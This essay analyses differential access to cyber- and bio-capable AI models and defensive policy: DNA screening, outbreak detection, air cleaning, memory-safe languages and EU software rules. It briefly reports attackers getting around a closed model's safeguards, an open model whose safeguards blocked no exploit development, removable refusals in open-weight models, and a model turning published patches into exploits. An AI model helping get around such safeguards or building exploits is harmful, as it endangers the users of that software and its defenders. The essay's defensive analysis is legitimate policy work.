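If a lag of 4 to 7 months applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would have appeared between August and November 2026. That estimate may be too early. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers can match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. According to The Decoder, when AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3, they found it the strongest open-weight model yet on cyber tasks but far behind the leading US models. CAISI had reached a similar conclusion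 about GLM-5.2.

Some attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model. The Chinese group that used Claude Code in its 2025 attacks got around the safeguards on a closed model. A state may also build a comparable model or steal one. Many ARTEX users, meanwhile, managed with cheap open-weight models. Attackers already have models that are dangerous to an organization with weak enough defenses, so withholding the newest model gives that organization little protection.

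The value of a head start also depends on how long repairs take. With a five-month lag, an organization that needs nine months to repair its systems is exposed for the last four. If it must first wait three months for admission to an access program, it is exposed for seven months.

This calculation leaves out how much of the work is already done when attackers catch up. Suppose the organization has 90 vulnerable machines and repairs them at a steady rate of ten a month. One machine left open to attackers for one month counts as one machine-month of exposure:

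| Head start | Machines still vulnerable when attackers get the model | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 405 machine-months |
| 2 months | 70 | 245 machine-months |
| 5 months | 40 | 80 machine-months |
| 9 months | 0 | 0 |

A five-month head start covers a little over half of the repair time but removes about 80 percent of the exposure, because fewer machines are unrepaired when attackers get the model and the last of them is repaired sooner afterward. The organization gets this benefit only if it starts at once. If it spends the first eight months getting a budget approved, all 90 machines will still be unrepaired when attackers get the model.

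Publishing a repair can end the head start early. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI reports that the model turned them into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore use flaws that only a stronger model could have found, unless software makers get repairs to users soon after publishing them.

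### Biological safeguards and publication

Developers also restrict what their models will do in biology by training them to refuse dangerous requests and by running classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the models' answers. A developer can relax these limits for researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked, which is a form of differential access. The screening also hinders defenders, because someone designing a vaccine and someone planning an attack may ask some of the same questions.

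Classifiers protect only models that the developer runs itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers and can often train away its refusals. Some developers therefore remove hazardous material from the data before training. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, and its partners excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, their open model of DNA sequences.

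O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of it, far more than models with ordinary safeguards, and performed normally on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering works best when that information is also hard to find elsewhere, which depends on what scientists publish.

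*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. Publication gives attackers little if they already have the knowledge or would soon discover it themselves. It helps defenders more if they are better able to apply the knowledge, if more people start working on a defense as a result, and if a good solution exists and can spread easily. Shevlane and Dafoe find that disclosing software flaws often favors defense on these grounds, but they warn against assuming the same of AI research.

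Biology meets the last of these conditions less well than software does. A software maker that learns of a flaw can usually write a patch, whereas scientists who learn how a pathogen could become more dangerous may have no vaccine to offer for years. One reason to publish anyway has been that attackers lack laboratory skill, so professional scientists could make much better use of a paper than an amateur could. That reason weakens if AI helps amateurs apply what they read, though the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found little sign of this.

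Biologists have considered differential access to research before. In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended that two teams leave details out of papers on how a bird flu virus could spread between ferrets, and that only people who needed those details for public health receive them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough, given the complex national and international laws involved. The board then reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, and both papers came out that year. Restricting access is easier for an AI developer, which can check users and record what they do, than for a scientist, who loses control of a paper after emailing it.

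Ee and Kraprayoon expect similar problems adapting as AI becomes more capable in biology. The time needed is very different, however. Suppose a country needs five years of steady progress to provide respirators for its population and clean air in its buildings. By the same calculation as for the 90 machines, a five-month head start would remove only about 16 percent of the exposure. Early access to a model could also speed up vaccine design, but design has not been the slow stage.

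Restrictions on biological capabilities have to last much longer than those on cyber capabilities, or work alongside barriers that still work after models spread, such as checks on who orders DNA. Delaying an open-weight release by six months could give software makers time to repair a good share of their worst flaws, but a health ministry would have time for little more than planning.

### Helping the best defended first

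Critics object that early access goes to organizations that already have the best security. Project Glasswing's launch partners have large security teams, while hospitals, utilities and other organizations with weaker security mostly had to wait. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators appear less involved in the developers' programs. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restrictions can widen the gap between well-resourced organizations and everyone else.

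Giving large software makers access first makes sense because their repairs protect customers who could never have found the flaws themselves. Security and cloud companies can also pass on the benefits. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), Cisco, CrowdStrike, IBM and other partners use Daybreak models in work for their own clients. The partner keeps access to the model and gives the client the findings, so a small utility can benefit without learning to run the model or passing OpenAI's checks.

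This reply is weakest for custom equipment and old systems that no large company maintains. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest choosing some defenders by the harm an attack on them would cause, starting with energy, water, transport and communications. But hospitals and utilities often lack the staff to fit new tools to their systems, so installation support may help them more than earlier access. OpenAI's subsidies for water systems and local governments partly address this by including training, though they came five months after large companies got Mythos Preview.

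### Who decides

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new center of power in the security industry. Companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also depend on AI developers for access to the best models. The developers have a financial interest in who gets access. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue. This may tempt OpenAI to favor large customers or to exaggerate how dangerous a model is.

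Governments could take over some of the decisions. IAPS argues that the US government understands threats better than developers do because it has classified intelligence. But it also breaks into foreign networks, and its agencies might prefer not to disclose some of the flaws they find. It would also tend to favor its own country. Project Glasswing's first participants were mostly large US firms, while much of the software and equipment the world relies on comes from elsewhere.

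No arrangement removes this concentration of power while access remains restricted. Published criteria, an appeals process and outside audits would make favoritism easier to detect. A fixed end date for each restriction would limit how long each decision matters. End dates suit cyber capabilities better than biology, because open-weight models are likely to end the advantage of early access to cyber capabilities within a year anyway. Restrictions in biology may need to last many years, so public oversight of who gets access is more important there.

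### When capable models spread

The simplest objection to gatekeeping is that it eventually fails. Once someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, attackers can run it without identity checks or monitoring. In the tests that The Decoder described, for example, Kimi K3's safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive operations. A developer can also train a cheaper model on a restricted model's answers, which is known as distillation and which Ee and Kraprayoon consider very hard to stop.

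Supporters of differential access mostly agree, and claim only that it gives defenders time. Ee and Kraprayoon compare a wasted head start to China's experience with COVID-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated and the vaccines were less effective than Western mRNA ones, so many people died when the controls ended. Similarly, restricting a model without repairing systems would only delay attacks.

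Defenders can also get a new head start with each generation of models. If developers keep giving them the best model first and open-weight models stay five months behind, defenders will always search with better tools than attackers who rely on public models. The advantage would disappear if open-weight models caught up with closed ones, or if a developer released its most capable model to everyone at once.

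## Measures that move the balance in biology

Holding back a dangerous AI model gives defenders time, but in biology that time helps only if they use it to put in place protections that work against a real attack. These protections apply in roughly this order: laws and supplier checks before a pathogen is released, monitoring soon after, clean air and respirators to slow its spread, and usually vaccines last.

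### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Nearly 190 countries have joined, and each must also outlaw such weapons on its own territory. The Soviet Union violated the treaty with its secret program.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto a response. A handful of staff support the convention, while the organization that polices the chemical weapons treaty has about 500. Members spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheaters and expose biodefense and commercial secrets.

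The worry that inspections would miss cheaters is reasonable. The Biological Weapons Convention permits work on pathogens for protective and other peaceful purposes, so inspectors have to judge what a laboratory is for as well as what it contains. The same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a contagious agent doesn't require a large stockpile. Inspectors would be more likely to detect a program employing tens of thousands of people than a small team. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. AI might detect oddities in trade records or satellite images, but inspectors would still need access to the laboratories.

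The Biological Weapons Convention makes attacks harder even without inspectors. A government that breaks it has to hide the work, and secrecy stops scientists from learning from one another's mistakes, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in the Soviet case. The treaty creates this obstacle for very little money. But it can't do much to stop a government that has decided to cheat, and its effect on terrorists depends on national police and on how easily terrorists can get materials.

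### Checking orders for DNA

Synthesis screening controls access to materials. A company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and why they want the sequence before deciding whether to fill the order. The industry screened orders voluntarily for decades. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* notes that the US government issued guidance only twice in that time and had no means of enforcing it.

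Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024), a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the voluntary system by placing disguised orders for pieces of a historic pandemic virus with 38 suppliers, in coordination with the FBI. Thirty-six filled the order. The result shows that many suppliers either weren't screening properly or had software that was easy to fool. It doesn't mean that 36 companies would have supplied a usable weapon, since a customer with only the pieces would still face the laboratory work that defeats most novices.

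Microsoft researchers tested screening software in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI design tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and the software missed many of them. Software makers then updated their programs, which caught about 97 percent of the versions judged most likely to still work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so they couldn't tell how many would have been harmful.

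The repair is a rare biological defense that can be deployed as quickly as a software patch. It required no clinical trials or manufacturing, and one update could protect every supplier that used the program. The remaining 3 percent matters more if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, so records and reports of suspicious orders are as important as the matching software.

Screening also costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning customers away, as the head of a DNA company explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (Gammack). A competitor that skips screening may win the sale, which is why companies are asking for a law that binds all of them. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in asking Congress for one, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

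### What the rules now require

The United States has moved furthest toward compulsory screening. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, a presidential order in May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, about 15 months after that deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027.

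A new U.S. policy requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test suppliers with realistic trick orders. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

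A US policy requires new benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, to block any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorized. It doesn't cover the many machines already in use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who notes that manufacturers are encouraged but not required to buy back or exchange old machines. She also points out that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch.

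The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework* estimates that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and private companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. Two bills in Congress would cover all suppliers. The policy also makes NIST's duties depend on available funding. If the government doesn't pay for testing, the rule could work much like the old honor system.

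Britain's October 2024 guidance on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids applies to suppliers, customers and makers of benchtop synthesisers, regardless of who funds them. Under the guidance, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask for updated information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The guidance covers more people than the US policy but lacks its penalties. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would add binding duties, and until they apply, companies mostly follow voluntary standards. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*.

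National screening rules can also push DNA orders abroad. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* proposes adding screening to the agenda of US–China talks on AI. This is sensible because suppliers would bear the burden and neither government would have to give up anything it values highly.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030 and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order placed with a random supplier would have a 72 percent chance of being caught. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid that risk by ordering from them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want disclosures to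 leave attackers unsure who screens, which is hard to reconcile with the public's interest in knowing whether the rules work.

### Finding an outbreak early

Once an attacker has released a pathogen, defenders can look for it in sewage, which carries genetic material from everyone connected to the pipes, including people who feel well. Laboratories can use a targeted test, which finds only the pathogens it was designed to detect, or sequence whatever genetic material is in the sample, an approach called metagenomic sequencing. Studies during COVID-19 found that targeted tests could often detect the virus when roughly one person in 10,000 was infected, though results varied widely.

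Metagenomic sequencing can find an unexpected pathogen, but it is less sensitive than a test for a known one because nearly all the genetic fragments in sewage come from bacteria and other harmless sources. Suppose one fragment in ten million comes from the pathogen when 1 percent of the population is infected. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments would expect about 100 from the pathogen. It would expect ten if 0.1 percent were infected, and only one if 0.01 percent were, which is probably too few to identify anything new. Software also has to recognize those few fragments as a threat, for instance because they look engineered or because their number keeps doubling.

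The next table applies these thresholds to an invented city of ten million people, in which an outbreak starts with one infection and doubles every five days. Test results take a week, the upper end of the five to seven days that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has given for routine sewage testing.

| Share infected when the sample contains a clear signal | Days since first infection | People infected when the sample is taken | People infected when results arrive |
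|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 | 100,000 | about 264,000 |
| 0.1% | 66 | 10,000 | about 26,000 |
| 0.01% | 50 | 1,000 | about 2,600 |

In this example, sequencing ten times as much brings detection forward by about 17 days, and cutting the wait for results from seven days to two brings it forward by five. Both help, but doctors would probably notice an ordinary severe disease well before 1 percent of a city had it, as they did in Wuhan in 2019. Metagenomic monitoring is most useful against the "silent" pathogen that Patel and colleagues describe, which infects many people before anyone falls ill.

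Testing travelers can reveal an infection before it is common locally. A CDC program that tests volunteers arriving at US airports found one variant of the COVID-19 virus a week before any other US report and another 43 days before any other report in North America. Testers were already looking for this virus, so these results are weaker evidence that the approach would detect a new virus early.

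The United States already tests sewage in much of the country, mostly for known diseases. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends expanding metagenomic sequencing and writing requirements for coverage and detection time into law. It also recommends a trust fund that releases money automatically in an emergency. Steady funding is important because a monitoring system may find nothing alarming for years, which makes it easy to cut.

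### Clean air in the laboratory and in buildings

Ventilation replaces indoor air, filters remove particles from it, and germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates pathogens in it. Engineers compare the three in equivalent air changes per hour, the number of room volumes of clean air that would have to be supplied each hour to have the same effect. Going from two to ten air changes an hour cuts the steady level of an airborne pathogen by about 80 percent, if the air is well mixed and little else removes the pathogen.

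Rethink Priorities' *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* finds filtration relatively cost-effective up to the 8 to 12 air changes per hour that hospitals aim for. Heavy ventilation is expensive, and impossible in many existing buildings. Ultraviolet lamps are easy to add, silent and potentially more efficient. Conventional lamps use a wavelength that can injure eyes and skin, so they usually shine across the room above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates living tissue, so it may be usable throughout an occupied room. Researchers are still studying its long-term safety and the ozone that the lamps produce.

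Far-ultraviolet lamps work very well in the laboratory. Eadie and colleagues (2022) installed them in a room-sized chamber in Britain and continuously released a common bacterium that can cause disease in people. The lamps cut the airborne level by 98 percent, equivalent to 184 air changes an hour, which is far more than any practical ventilation system can deliver.

There is less evidence from real buildings, and it is more mixed. In a hospital in Lima, Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. About 35 percent of the animals breathing untreated air became infected, compared with 9.5 percent when conventional ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward. This is good evidence that the light works on air from real patients, but the animals stayed in their enclosures, whereas people move between treated and untreated spaces. A randomized trial in Australian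 care homes, published in 2025, found no significant fall in respiratory infections on its main measure, although a secondary analysis suggested a drop of about 12 percent.

If lamps prevent 80 percent of transmission in the rooms that have them, but half of all transmission happens elsewhere or at very close range, they reduce overall transmission by only 40 percent. That would lower a pathogen's reproduction number from 3 to 1.8, and the outbreak would keep growing. Lamps in a few buildings can therefore protect the people inside without bringing an epidemic under control, and putting lamps in more of the places where people meet may do more than buying stronger ones.

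Respirators have a similar gap between equipment and use. An N95 respirator must filter at least 95 percent of test particles, and reusable models can do better. In a large trial in Bangladesh, a program promoting simpler cloth and surgical masks raised the share of people wearing them properly from 13 to 42 percent, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9 percent. This modest effect is weak evidence of what would happen if a frightened population wore good respirators all day, but the trial suggests that getting people to wear protection is at least as hard as making it.

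The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes using federal grants to ensure that each critical employee has access to a reusable respirator. At a hypothetical $50 each, equipping 50 million workers would cost $2.5 billion, not counting storage, fitting and replacement filters. Unlike a vaccine, the respirators would be ready on the first day of an outbreak.

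Adoption of air-cleaning systems is slow. In 2023 an American engineering society published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols in buildings, but it is voluntary unless local rules require it. *FAR-UV Technology and Germicidal Ultraviolet (GUV) Energy* (Linder, Zhu and colleagues) traces the renewed interest in germicidal ultraviolet systems to the difficulty of getting people to accept masks and vaccines during COVID-19. People don't have to do anything to benefit from cleaner air, but building owners have to pay for it, and most of the benefit goes to others. Air cleaning is therefore unlikely to spread far without subsidies or building codes.

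### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021, the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests ready for use within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funding partnership, leads the vaccine work. For COVID-19, 326 days passed between the release of the virus's genome and the first authorization of a fully tested vaccine. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model to estimate that meeting the 100-day target could by itself have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths. Adding investment in manufacturing and health systems raised the estimate to about 11 million.

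AI would help with some parts of this schedule much more than others:

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Choosing and improving the vaccine's target | Confirming the design in a laboratory |
| Early trials | Paperwork, choice of doses to test | Volunteers' immune responses, which take weeks |
| Large trials | Finding places where cases are rising | Waiting for enough participants to catch the disease |
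| Manufacture | Adjusting processes, spotting faults | Equipment, raw materials, filling vials, checking batches |
| Delivery | Planning shipments | Staff, cold storage, public willingness |

The large trial is the hardest step to shorten because its length depends on how quickly participants fall ill in the epidemic. If 15,000 participants receive a placebo and 0.1 percent of them fall ill each week, researchers need ten weeks to see 150 cases, and more computing can't shorten that wait. Regulators could authorize a vaccine based on immune responses alone, but only if earlier work had shown which responses protect people.

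The mission therefore depends on doing as much of the work as possible before an outbreak. CEPI plans to develop prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, so that when a new member of a family appears, scientists can adapt a vaccine already tested in people. The Belfer Center recommends that major hospitals keep trial teams and contracts ready, and that the government pay companies to reserve laboratory and factory capacity for emergencies. These measures cost money even in years with no pandemic, and they help least against a pathogen from a family nobody prepared for.

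Even if a vaccine arrived in 100 days, cases in the hypothetical city outbreak would grow a millionfold in that time if nothing slowed them. If clean air and respirators stretched the doubling time from five days to 20, cases would grow only 32-fold. A faster vaccine and pathogen-agnostic defenses like these are each far more useful when combined with the other.

### When policy moves the other way

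In August 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services said it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, justified the decision mainly by claiming that mRNA vaccines don't protect effectively against upper-airway infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, and that a single mutation can make them ineffective. The department said it would move the money to "safer, broader" vaccine technologies. It let some late-stage contracts finish and left other uses of mRNA alone.

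The first reason is partly right, since protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months. But protection against severe illness and death lasted longer, and that matters most in a catastrophe. The second reason is a weak argument for abandoning mRNA vaccines in particular, because mutations can undermine many kinds of vaccine and mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to update. The department had already backed an alternative that uses whole inactivated viruses and might protect against more strains, which would be a real gain if it worked. However, making such vaccines generally requires growing a virus first, so they are a poor replacement when a vaccine is needed quickly.

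The decision made a fast response less likely by weakening the laboratories, trials and factories it would need, even though no pathogen changed and no attacker gained a new tool. The loss is partial because other governments and companies continue to develop mRNA vaccines, and nobody will be able to measure it unless there is an outbreak. The episode shows at least as clearly as any of the successes that policy can affect the balance.

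### Choosing what to speed up

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It differs from differential access, which concerns who gets a capability first. Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) divide the technologies worth speeding up into three kinds. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies reduce the harm from its misuse, and substitutes provide the same benefits with less risk.

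Screening software is a safety technology for DNA synthesis. Respirators, air filters and ultraviolet lamps are unusually good defensive technologies because they are of almost no use to an attacker. Some vaccine research is less clear-cut, because studying how a virus might evade immunity could help scientists design a better vaccine but could also help someone plan an attack. By this reasoning, a funder choosing between two equally promising projects should prefer the one that would help an attacker less, and should try to finish it before the dangerous capability spreads.

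The main difficulty is predicting how people will use a technology. AI tools that design proteins for medicine also produced the altered sequences in Microsoft's study. People could die if slowing such tools down delays or prevents new drugs. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, favors a compromise in which large public projects produce biological data but only legitimate scientists can access the most dangerous datasets. Clean air and respirators avoid most of this difficulty, which is a good reason to fund them even if forecasts about AI turn out to be wrong.

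### RAND's layers

RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (Guerra et al., August 2026) proposes a strategy that combines several of these measures. It groups them into four theories of defense: controlling information, controlling materials, detecting misuse early, and deterring attackers by being able to respond quickly and trace an attack to its source. Three of its nine proposed mitigations limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one extends screening of products and customers.

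These four access controls work best against people with few resources. If, hypothetically, each of the strategy's six preventive mitigations independently stopped 40 percent of attempts, an attacker who had to get past all six would succeed about 5 percent of the time. A state with its own AI models and means of making DNA could ignore the four access controls and would succeed 36 percent of the time. RAND accepts that access controls may not stop such attackers, and relies more on detection and deterrence against them.

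Detection depends on combining weak signals. Someone who questions several AI models, approaches several DNA suppliers and buys equipment from several vendors may look harmless to each of them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* reports RAND's conclusion that spotting the pattern requires a shared system that no single organization can provide. Such a system would collect information on many innocent scientists and would need rules on who may see that information. It would do little against a state that never used commercial suppliers.

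RAND's analysis focuses on the steps before an attack, from the first idea to a finished weapon. The Belfer Center covers more of what happens after an attack, including protective equipment, trials and manufacturing reserves. Its approach is better suited to an attacker nobody can deter or detect in time, because people would still have some protection after the release. RAND's approach is likely to be cheaper where prevention works.

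Both depend on governments acting well before they have proof of an attack. RAND warns that some of its safeguards will take years to build and test, and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

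## Measures that move the balance in computer security

Making software secure, like cleaning the air in a building, often benefits other people more than whoever pays for it. The company that could remove a flaw before release usually isn't the one that loses money when an attacker uses it.

### Who pays for a breach

Suppose a software maker has 10,000 business customers. Each has a 1 percent chance per year of a breach through the maker's product, and a breach costs the customer $100,000, so together the customers expect to lose $10 million a year. For $2 million a year, the maker could review its code well enough to halve the risk, which would save the customers $5 million a year. But if breaches cost the maker only a tenth as much as they cost its customers, through lost sales and extra support work, the review would save the maker only $500,000 a year. The maker doesn't do the review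 because it would lose $1.5 million a year by doing so.

The maker would break even on the review if breaches cost it 40 percent as much as they cost its customers, so a law that made it liable for enough of their losses could change its decision. Customers can't tell a well-reviewed program from a badly reviewed one before buying, so a careless maker could charge an extra $200 for a review and keep the money. This stops customers from solving the problem themselves by paying the extra $200 each, even though a proper review would save each of them an expected $500.

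The customers may also pass some of the cost on to the people affected by a leak, because companies are rarely liable for those people's losses, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes.

Liability works only if it falls on whoever could have prevented the breach. In the Equifax case, the flaw was in free software whose volunteer developers had already released a patch, so making them pay would have punished the wrong people. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle US claims. Developers of advanced AI models might also be responsible for a breach. Withers recommends that the US government clarify what reasonable care requires of them and when they are liable for cyberattacks that use their models.

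### Languages that rule out a kind of flaw

Much basic software is written in C and C++, older languages that let a faulty program read or write memory it shouldn't. Attackers can use these errors to take over a device. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them through automatic checks. Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust about five years ago and left most of the old code in place.

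Memory-safety flaws made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 percent in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

Google got this result without rewriting the whole system because developers gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, while new code adds more. Rust reduced the number of new flaws, leaving fewer zero-days for attackers to find.

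Google found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its older C and C++ code. One flaw is a tiny sample, but chance alone can't explain the difference. Even if the expected number were five or six, the density would be about 900 times lower than in the older code. The comparison has a more serious problem, because researchers have had much longer to find flaws in the old code. But if they had also found only a tenth of the flaws in the Rust code so far, the difference would still be about a hundredfold.

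The one flaw never reached a public release, and a separate protection in Android's memory system would have prevented attackers from using it. About 4 percent of the Rust code sits in blocks marked "unsafe," where programmers do some of the checking themselves, so a second layer of defense is still useful.

Google is assessing its own project here, and its teams may have chosen Rust for the parts of Android where it worked best. But the change also had benefits besides security. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers had to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Benefits like these give a software maker a reason to adopt such a measure even if its customers bear the whole cost of breaches.

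Rust can't protect phones that already run flawed code and no longer get updates. In November 2026, Google fixed a critical memory flaw in Android code that dates to 2017. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that 43.6 percent of active Android devices run versions too old to get the fix, though it isn't clear that all of them have the flaw. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), the NCSC's annual review still treats prevention as the long-term answer, because manual patching can't keep pace with machines that find flaws.

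### A safer default, and where attackers went next

For years, criminals emailed people Office documents containing macros, small programs that run inside a document. Office displayed a warning, but the recipient could dismiss it with one click. In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet, and the block was much harder to remove than the warning.

Proofpoint, an email security company, found that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. Much of the fall came before Microsoft's block had reached most users, probably because attackers prepared after Microsoft announced its plans. By 2023, macros had almost disappeared from the campaigns Proofpoint tracked.

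The attackers moved to other file types. Over the same nine months, campaigns using compressed archives, disk images and Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175 percent. In early 2023, many attackers switched to documents for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, until Microsoft blocked dangerous attachments there too. Phishing, in which attackers trick people with fraudulent messages, remains common. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that phishing was one of four familiar routes that together accounted for 88 percent of incidents at large organizations in the NCSC's latest annual review.

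The new default therefore closed one route and forced attackers to spend time finding others, but there is no good evidence that it reduced successful attacks overall. The great advantage of a default is that it protects even a small firm that has no security staff and never opens the settings menu. Governments can also require safer defaults. Since April 2024, Britain has banned the sale of consumer smart devices that share one standard password.

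### Deadlines for repairing exploited flaws

In November 2021, CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw on its list of exploited vulnerabilities by a set date. The usual deadline has been two or three weeks, though older flaws got more time when the list began. CISA can also set much shorter deadlines, as in July 2025, when it gave agencies one day to fix a flaw in Citrix network equipment.

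The list is much shorter than the general catalog of flaws, so an agency that can't fix everything quickly at least knows which flaws to fix first.

CISA reported in 2023 that agencies repaired listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. In 2024 Bitsight, a company that rates organizations' security from outside, found that organizations worldwide took a median of 174 days to repair listed flaws and 621 days to repair the rest. The newer Moody's figures, which also use Bitsight data, show a much smaller gap between the two.

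The order can't account for all of these gaps. Flaws on the list are often famous, and most of the organizations in Bitsight's data didn't have to follow the order. A fairer test compares agencies that must meet the deadlines with organizations that face the same flaws but have no deadlines. Bitsight found that the agencies do better, though they may differ from the other organizations in other ways too. Neither comparison shows how many breaches the faster repairs prevented.

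Deadlines also start too late to stop the first attacks, because CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it. And they don't help when no patch exists. When a maker stops supporting a network edge device, phasing it out is often the only real fix, and in February 2026 CISA ordered agencies to phase out such devices.

### New duties for software makers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further than CISA's order because it covers most products sold in the EU that have software or a network connection, wherever the maker is based. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. They must also report severe security incidents. These duties apply even to products that were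 already on sale.

The larger change comes in December 2027, when new products will have to reach the market without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. Makers will also have to provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For the maker in the earlier example, a 15 percent annual chance of a $10 million fine would be enough to justify the cost of the code review.

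A separate EU directive treats software as a product, so its maker can be liable for defects without proof of negligence, including defects it could have repaired with a security update. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member countries to write it into national law. Only individual people can claim, and only for losses such as injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted personal data. The 10,000 business customers in the example could not claim, so the directive wouldn't change the maker's decision about the review.

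| Rule | Applies from | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU reporting of exploited flaws | September 2026 | Doesn't require secure design |
| EU product liability for software | December 2026 | No claims by businesses |
| EU secure design and updates | December 2027 | Mostly new products; separate rules for cars and medical devices |
| US secure-design pledge | May 2024 | Voluntary |

Both EU laws exempt free software that volunteers develop outside any business, but a company that builds such software into a product becomes responsible for it.

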